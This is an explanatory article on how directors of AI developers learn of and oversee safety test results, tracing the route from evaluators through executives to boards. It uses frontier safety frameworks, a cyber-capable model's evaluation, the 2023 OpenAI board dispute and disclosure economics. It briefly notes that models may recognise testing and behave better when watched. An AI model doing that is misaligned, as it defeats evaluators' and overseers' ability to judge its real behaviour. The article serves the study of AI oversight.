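# How boards of AI companies learn about and oversee safety evaluation results

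## How a safety test result reaches a company's directors

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems, and for unintended behaviour. The results bear on whether a company should keep training a model, let its staff use it or release it to the public. Executives make most of these decisions, and the board of directors oversees them. The people who run the tests usually work several levels below the board, so a result passes through several people before a director sees it.

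### Directors, officers and committees

Directors are legally responsible for overseeing a company, though most of them do not work there. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the developer of the Claude models, describes the ordinary arrangement, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team. The members of that team, called officers, run the company day to day. An independent director holds no executive post and has no tie to the company that could compromise their judgment. Boards delegate detailed work to committees, which are small groups of directors who follow one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay, and report back to the full board.

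Directors know less than officers because of how the job works. An officer in charge of a model's training may hear of a surprising test result the same day, in a meeting or a chat channel, while a director hears of it when someone decides to tell the board. Most directors have other work, meet a limited number of times a year and read papers that management wrote. They can ask for more information, but they can't ask about a test they don't know took place. At AI developers, much of the raw material also needs a specialist to interpret it, and security rules limit who may see it.

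Some gap between what management knows and what the board knows is healthy, since a board that knew everything would be doing management's job. The gap becomes dangerous when the executive whose decisions the board should check also controls what the board hears. OpenAI's directors said they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 because he had not been consistently candid with them. Many large companies give the board a second source of information through internal audit, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board.

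### What a safety evaluation measures

In a typical safety evaluation, researchers give a model questions or tasks and analyse its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, while others test for problem behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it on Astra, a model it released in September 2026, with the public version's protections switched off. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for the company's previous flagship, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The test can't measure ability beyond a perfect score, so the other tests mattered more. Experts found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combine them into an attack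 that escaped the browser's protective barrier. During testing, the model also found and used two previously unreported flaws in other software.

Results like these need interpretation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to prompt the model or equip it with tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave better when they do. Because these qualifications take more space than a one-line score, they are easy to drop when somebody shortens a report.

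### How a framework ties results to decisions

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which results require which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research, with two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at the "Critical" level poses an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them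 without human help. The 2025 version commits OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. A written condition can still leave wide room for judgment about whether a model has met it.

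Companies make safety decisions about a model before they decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computing environments, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A board that hears about a model only when its release is near has missed the earlier decisions, including some about risks that arise inside the company.

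Astra shows how quickly a company can move from a safety warning to a release. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Later that month, OpenAI said it had also paused two weeks of training and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released Astra with stronger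 protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. The 27 days from the first public warning to the release could fall entirely between two meetings of a board that meets once a quarter.

### From the test team to the full board

OpenAI's 2025 framework describes the route in enough detail to trace a result along it. Other developers use different names and may have fewer steps, but information can be lost in the same ways wherever staff report upward through management.

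The test team makes the first selection before there is any result, when it chooses what to test and how hard to push the model. At OpenAI this work belongs to management. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head of preparedness post the company advertised sat within its Safety Systems organisation and included developing threat models and running evaluations. In August 2026 OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had broken up the preparedness team. A spokesperson said in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company's research leaders for the three risk areas all report to the head of safety.

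Time limits also narrow the testing. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before release and reduced the scope of its work, but then received four days. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A board that learns only that an outside group tested the model would not know about the short schedule or the reduced scope.

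The next step is a written summary. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. These tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, since nobody can test a real attack on a power grid. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations they consider important for interpreting them. Because this is a matter of judgment, they may leave out a strange transcript or a tester's doubt about whether the model was really trying. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains. Some shortening is unavoidable. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public account of the model's testing, the Preparedness Framework results begin only on page 71, and a system card is already a condensed version of the underlying records.

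Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, which improves the evidence but takes time. The group then makes a recommendation, which reduces uncertain evidence to a category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, explains that the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. A director who receives only the label therefore cannot tell whether testers saw the ability or were unable to rule it out.

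OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept or reject the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, so a record of any disagreement should exist. But directors normally receive a decision already made, along with the decision-maker's reasons. That executive has weighed the test results together with launch dates and competitors' plans, and has little reason to present the safety evidence separately.

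The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board comes next. Under the framework, the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from management. Visibility into a process doesn't guarantee access to its results, and the framework's rules on decision-making don't specify any document that management must send the committee without being asked, or a deadline for sending one. What the committee learns therefore depends largely on whether its members know what to request. OpenAI used similarly loose wording in November 2026, writing that the advisory group "may" review its safety determinations and the committee "may" oversee them.

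In the last step, the committee reports to the full board, where a safety matter is one of many agenda items and may get only a few minutes of oral report. At OpenAI, it is not obvious which board that is, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and the commercial company has a board of its own. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026, he became a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. A third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the most serious risks for the purposes of EU rules.

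### What directors receive and what they can do with it

"The board was informed" can mean that directors received a notice, a summary or the evidence itself. A notice may say only that a decision was made, for example, that management has released Astra with additional safeguards, but directors then know there is something to ask about. A summary may include results, for example, that Astra scored 100% on a hacking test, that experts watched it break out of a protected browser, and that the company places it at the Critical level. Directors can then question management's reasoning, though only on the facts management chose to include. If they also get the test set-ups, the records of what the model did, the outside evaluators' full reports and any written dissent, they or an expert working for them can check whether the summary is fair.

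Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information auditors might need along similar lines. Their scale starts with policies and organisation charts, then moves through internal reports, staff interviews and incident records to model evaluations, logs and code. They argue that access to the technical material improves checking but raises the risk of leaks. The same trade-off applies to directors, but the risk of leaks is a better reason to control how they see the evidence, for instance on company premises or through a trusted expert, than to never show it to them.

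Directors may have a right to be informed, which obliges management to tell them something, or a right to approve, which prevents management from going ahead until they agree. Anthropic's rules contain both. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to give regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and selects some of its directors. The Trust can also approve or refuse the company's choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a stronger right that applies when Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it would add little to existing risk. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report that makes this case. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since version 3.0, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)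 took effect in July.

OpenAI's directors have a power between the two. The board can reverse management's decisions, and OpenAI (2025) states that the safety committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Unlike a requirement that directors approve a release, these powers don't stop it if directors do nothing, so they are of little use unless the information reaches directors in time.

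### The legal form of the main developers

How a company is set up determines which board ultimately receives safety test results and who can replace that board's members. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's commercial arm became one with permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One condition was that its directors consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring.

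| Developer | Legal form in late 2026 | Who has power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | PBC | The Long-Term Benefit Trust selects a share of the directors, designed to grow to a majority |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Shareholders; the founders hold shares with extra votes |
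| Microsoft | Listed company | Shareholders, none of whom has control |
| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a founder-controlled company | Elon Musk |

At Alphabet and Microsoft, AI models are one part of a much larger business, so the unit that produced a test result has to report it upward before it can reach the parent board, which has many other matters to consider. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the shareholder vote, so directors who wanted to act on an alarming result would be confronting the person who can remove them.

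## OpenAI, 2022 to 2023: a board that relied on its chief executive

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive on November 17, 2023 had decided that they could no longer rely on what he told them. Four days later, the company agreed to take him back. The public knew the story mainly from interviews and press reports until spring 2026, when former directors and executives testified under oath in the trial of Musk v. Altman in Oakland, California. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves.

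OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and the nonprofit's board oversaw both. By November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three saw little of the company's daily business. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley on the premises about as often as the board met. McCauley told the court that the nonprofit structure depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

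### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board beforehand and that directors learned of the launch on Twitter (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). She gave the same account under oath in a video deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Toner recalled seeing screenshots on Twitter. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she came to believe that Altman was not motivated to help directors oversee the company.

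Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had gone ahead "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had given much the same account two years earlier, outside the lawsuit.

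Toner and Zilis must mean the directors outside management when they speak of "the board", because Altman and Brockman were also directors and ran the company that launched the product. The outside directors received neither advance notice of the launch nor a summary of test results. In the reported testimony, neither woman described Altman hiding a dangerous finding. The harm was that the outside directors had no chance to ask about testing before the product's release.

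### What directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed new models before release. It was a joint committee with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, and not a board of directors. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and compared making AI models to alchemy because there was no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. DSB approval therefore gave modest assurance, but a director could still ask whether a model had been approved and get a yes or no answer.

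In the 2024 interview, which was not under oath, Toner said Altman had often given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. As a result, she said, they could not know how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

In one such case, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a press account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If the account is right, the statement did more damage than silence would have, because directors who hear nothing about a review may think to ask, but they will usually move on once told that a committee has approved something.

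Toner also explained why the directors took so long to act. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted her as saying that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for a discrepancy. Each discrepancy looked small by itself, and Altman was answering doubts about his own statements. After years of this, Toner said, all four directors who voted to dismiss him had stopped believing what he told them.

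Some of the discrepancies had nothing to do with safety. Toner said Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company but had not told the board that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. But directors who learn that an executive left out one fact will reasonably wonder whether he left out others, including ones they cannot check.

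### GPT-4 in India and the disputed exemption

Two further events involving the DSB happened at different times, concerned different models, and are supported by different evidence, though press accounts often conflate them.

In 2022 Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved the model. In a letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft first denied the test and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the model did not present a huge risk, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was worried about the precedent, because the company would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became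 more powerful.

Microsoft used the model before the review, according to sworn testimony. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a press account, reports that Altman failed to tell the directors. They learned of Microsoft's test later, from someone other than Altman, their chief executive. OpenAI required the review to come first, but the board evidently had no dependable way to learn when somebody broke that rule.

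The other event became known through Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, who testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive who had joined as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. Sutskever's testimony links the dispute to GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

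Altman allegedly made a false statement to another executive in this case, whereas in the India case he allegedly left something out when dealing with the directors. Murati and Kwon knew that the accounts conflicted, and as officers they had their own duty to keep the board informed. The independent directors heard the story in autumn 2023 from Sutskever, who had heard it from Murati.

Her testimony doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo went unreviewed. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made that claim when questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming Molo's facts were true and had no evidence of his own about what happened. When Sutskever was asked in his deposition whether the model had gone through the DSB, he said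 he did not know.

### The Sutskever memo

In 2023 the independent directors found a source of information other than Altman. Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said that he talked to the independent directors and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was saying. Sutskever said he put together a 52-page memo and sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

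On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He did not send the memo to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He also wrote a memo critical of Brockman and sent it to the board.

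Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He held back while he thought they would side with Altman, until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with the chief executive. When directors rely on an informal channel of this kind, they learn of a problem only once the informant judges it safe to speak, which may be long after they needed to know.

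OpenAI's lawyer then asked him how much of the memo he had checked himself.

| Subject in the memo | Where the information came from | What Sutskever did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed DSB review | Murati | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Why Altman left Y Combinator, a startup investor he once ran | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Did not speak to Lightcap |
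| Why Brockman left an earlier employer | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Alleged retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman | Largely Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between the two |
| Conflicting statements about how the company would be run | Altman's statements to Sutskever and to Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher | Had direct knowledge of what Altman told him |

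Sutskever thought that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that she had also told directors about her doubts about Altman. The directors could therefore hear the same complaints from two senior people and take this as confirmation, even though much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati. They had become less dependent on Altman partly by relying on her instead. The claim about Y Combinator had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached them.

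When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him and that he fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now regarded a second-hand report as an invitation to investigate further. In the memo he had suggested that the directors talk to two other employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they did.

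Secrecy would have made checking hard even for a more careful author, because every extra interview was another chance for Altman to find out. An internal auditor or an outside investigator who answers to the board has less of this problem than a colleague collecting screenshots in private, because asking questions is their job and the chief executive can't easily stop them.

The memo may still be accurate. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had undermined her, had pitted executives against one another and had at times deceived her. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman was telling them, and that other senior leaders had raised concerns. Murati testified under oath and lawyers could question her, so her testimony gives the memo's claims more weight. But she was Sutskever's main source for the memo, so her testimony isn't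 independent support.

### The dismissal and its reversal

The directors voted to remove Altman on November 16 and announced the decision the next day. They issued a brief public statement about his lack of candour but were reluctant to explain further. They made Murati interim chief executive. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) wrote that the documents from Murati mostly confuse her story. The directors had relied heavily on evidence from Murati, who did not support their decision to remove Altman.

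Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, which gave the staff somewhere to go. The letter is strong evidence that employees wanted Altman back. It is weaker evidence on whether he had been honest with the directors, because few signatories can have seen the evidence and some signed for other reasons. Sutskever himself signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Campbell signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

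Toner was also pressed to resign. By her account, reported in Fortune (2023), a lawyer told her that Altman's dismissal might destroy the company and that she would breach her duties as a director unless she resigned immediately. Toner answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Sutskever remembered her making the same point to OpenAI's executives, and testified that in those circumstances he definitely disagreed. On November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

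### The law firm's review

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's ouster. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report (OODAloop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024).

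WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them and him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not foreseen the turmoil the dismissal would cause at the company. Sutskever later also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

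The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, relied on WilmerHale's review when he responded to Toner's 2024 interview. He said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues and pointed out that WilmerHale had ruled out product safety as the basis for the decision. That fairly answers the theory that the directors acted because they had discovered a dangerous model, which Toner had also rejected. Her complaint was that directors could not tell how well the safety processes worked, and a board in that position may never find out whether a product is dangerous. The review's finding that trust broke down is compatible with what she said.

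The published summary also contains no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement accurately recounted their decision and reasons, which confirms only what they believed at the time.

After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline lets staff raise a concern without first finding a sympathetic director, as Sutskever had to, but it still depends on someone deciding to use it.

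### Altman's testimony and the verdict

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, and rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The denial Ortutay and O'Brien reported was general, while Murati had testified about a particular conversation that she said she had checked with Kwon. But Altman's critics had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. The jury also heard about OpenAI's later practice, including from Zico Kolter, who leads the safety committee the board set up afterwards and who testified about delayed releases.

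On May 18 all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. They deliberated for less than two hours and did not have to decide whom to believe. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had filed his suit in 2024. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal.

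International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. The jurors found that any harm to him had come before those dates, so their verdict was based on events that preceded ChatGPT. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and it has no bearing on whether Altman misled the directors in 2022 and 2023. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman misled them, since Musk was suing over the use of a charity, not the board's access to information.

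### What the directors lacked

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the independent directors needed a rule requiring management to notify them before a major release. Altman could have complied by sending one email.

Such a rule would not have been enough for the GPT-4 enhancements, because Altman did tell the directors something about them. If the press account is correct, the directors needed a second source, and the obvious one was the DSB. A copy of its decisions, sent directly to the directors, would have shown one approval rather than the three Altman reported. In the India case, they needed both a rule that someone report any breach of the review process to them and a person other than Altman responsible for reporting it.

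By autumn 2023 the board had a second source of information besides Altman, in Sutskever and Murati, but nobody had checked what they said. The directors could have hired a law firm to do so before they voted, as the new board did three weeks after Altman's dismissal. That would have taken time and risked alerting Altman, which is presumably part of why they hurried.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale agreed, but they couldn't make the decision last against the opposition of the staff, Microsoft and their own interim chief executive. A proper inquiry would have given them findings to show these opponents. It is uncertain whether the findings would have changed many minds, since employees also had jobs and shares to lose if the company collapsed.

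## Why a single source of information misleads a board

An executive who is a board's only source of information on a subject can mislead it without lying, by choosing which results to pass on, when, and in how much detail. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by modeling sellers who know more than their buyers and managers who know more than their shareholders. In these models, whether an interested party volunteers bad news depends heavily on what the listener already knows.

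### When directors know that a result exists

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyze the most hopeful case, in which a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may keep quiet but can't forge the proof, and buyers know the seller has the information.

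In the board's version of this example, the chief executive takes the seller's place and the board takes the buyers'. A safety test gives a model a score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely. The executive wants the board to think the score is high, perhaps because a launch depends on it.

Suppose the executive plans to reveal only scores above 0.6. If the executive stays silent, the directors infer that the score is between 0 and 0.6 and estimate 0.3. But an executive with a 0.5 would rather reveal it than let the board assume 0.3. Once every executive with a score above 0.3 reveals it, silence implies a score between 0 and 0.3, and the directors' estimate falls to 0.15. Executives with scores above 0.15 then prefer to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst possible score is left to hide and hiding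 it gains nothing.

Inferring bad news from management's silence depends on conditions that an AI developer's board may not meet. Results have to be easy to share, but security rules make some safety results difficult to share. Management and the board have to interpret the evidence the same way, which is hard when only one of them has technical training. Directors also have to be suspicious of silence, but those who are used to hearing little, as Helen Toner said OpenAI's were, have no particular reason to treat one more silence as bad news.

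### When directors don't know whether anyone ran a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. His answer was that outsiders may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for one with no forecast.

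An invented example shows how much an executive can hide in this way. Scores are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The executive has a result with probability p. Otherwise nobody has run the test, and the executive can't prove that. The board knows p but not whether the test was run. The executive reveals scores above a cutoff, t, and stays silent about the rest.

Silence can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − p there is no result, and the board's best guess is the average score, 1/2. With probability p × t there is a result below the cutoff, and such results average t/2. The board weights each guess by its probability:

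estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p·t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

An executive whose score is exactly t must do equally well by revealing it or staying silent, since otherwise the cutoff would lie somewhere else. The estimate after silence therefore has to equal t. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t = 1 − p

and solving for t gives

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

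| Chance that a result exists (p) | Executive withholds scores below | Chance that a result exists and the board never sees it | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

The directors in this example know that an executive who reports nothing may be withholding a bad result, so at p = 0.5 they lower their estimate from 0.50 to 0.41 when they hear nothing. But the withheld results average only 0.21, so the directors are too harsh on executives who had nothing to report and too generous to those who withheld a result.

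More testing doesn't help much by itself. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the executive reveals a larger share of results but also has more results to hide, so the chance that a bad result exists and never reaches the board stays slightly above a fifth. But if the directors know that a particular test took place, p equals 1 for that test and the cutoff drops to zero. A board therefore gains a great deal from knowing which tests the company ran, even before it sees any scores.

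Partial knowledge of which tests were run also helps a board. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the cutoff below which the firm withholds it. An executive should likewise withhold less when the board has an incomplete list of tests or has heard an employee mention one in passing.

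Knowing which tests took place also protects a board from selective reporting. Suppose a team tests a model in ten independent ways, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The highest of the ten scores will average 0.91. An executive who reports only that score has said nothing false, but a board that believes there was one test will think the model very safe.

Dye's models describe share markets, but directors, unlike most investors, can question the executive in person. An executive who is asked whether the company has tested an AI model for a certain ability has to answer truthfully, refuse or lie, and lying carries more legal and personal risk than leaving something out. But directors can only ask about abilities they have thought of, and they have to ask before the decision.

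### Reports that the board can't check

Executives often give a board a judgment, such as "the safeguards are adequate", without a supporting document. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's and who can say anything because the listener can't verify it.

Suppose the directors want an accurate estimate of the safety score, while the executive wants them to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. If the directors took exact figures at face value, the executive would report 0.6 when the score was 0.5. The directors would learn to subtract 0.1, the executive would add more, and soon the directors could not infer the score from the exact figure reported.

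Vague statements can still be credible. If both sides mind large errors much more than small ones (in the standard version, by the square of the error), the most the executive can credibly convey is whether the score is below or above 0.3. Directors who hear "below" assume 0.15, and those who hear "above" assume 0.65. An executive with a score of exactly 0.3 would like directors to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both. Executives with higher scores prefer to say "above" and those with lower scores prefer to say "below", so they tell the truth, but a board that hears "above" can't tell whether the score is 0.35 or 0.95.

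The executive can convey more detail to the board when their aims are closer. If the executive wants to inflate the score by only 0.02, the report can distinguish up to five categories of score. If the executive wants to inflate it by 0.25 or more, the board learns nothing from the report.

An honest executive with a stake in the outcome can therefore be expected to give a vague report, and pressing for a more exact figure won't help directors who can't check it. Seeing the test records would help, because the executive would then be giving them evidence. Real executives have some reason to be more precise than those in the model, since they deal with the same directors for years and a false figure may be discovered. A broad category is also not in itself a sign of bias, since safety frameworks rely on categories too.

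A duty to disclose doesn't keep a board from being misled either. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who has to release a piece of news but can choose how informative and complex to make it. Only sophisticated investors understand the complex version, which the manager may use to convey something more precisely or to keep people from understanding it. A board with one technically trained member is much like a mix of sophisticated and unsophisticated investors, and its other members have to rely on that colleague to follow the report.

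### Why a tougher board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) gives the best argument against relying only on an obvious response, appointing more demanding directors.

Directors use the same information to advise the chief executive and to monitor them. An executive who shares more gets better advice, but also gives the directors better grounds for blocking a project that the executive wants for personal reasons. Candour is riskier with a tough board than with a friendly one, which seldom interferes, so the executive tells a tough board less, and its directors become worse at both advising and monitoring. Shareholders may therefore be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

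If directors delay a release whenever a safety test result is ambiguous, the chief executive has a reason to wait until the ambiguity is resolved before telling them, or to put off the test.

The strength of the effect depends on what the executive stands to gain. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), a chief executive's ownership stake increases their willingness to share information, while private benefits reduce it. A large shareholder profits from the better decisions that informed advice allows, but someone who enjoys running things unchallenged has a reason to avoid that advice. At an AI developer, though, much of the damage from an unsafe model would fall on the public. Even a chief executive who owns many shares wouldn't bear most of that damage, so a friendly board may hear a good deal about strategy but little about safety.

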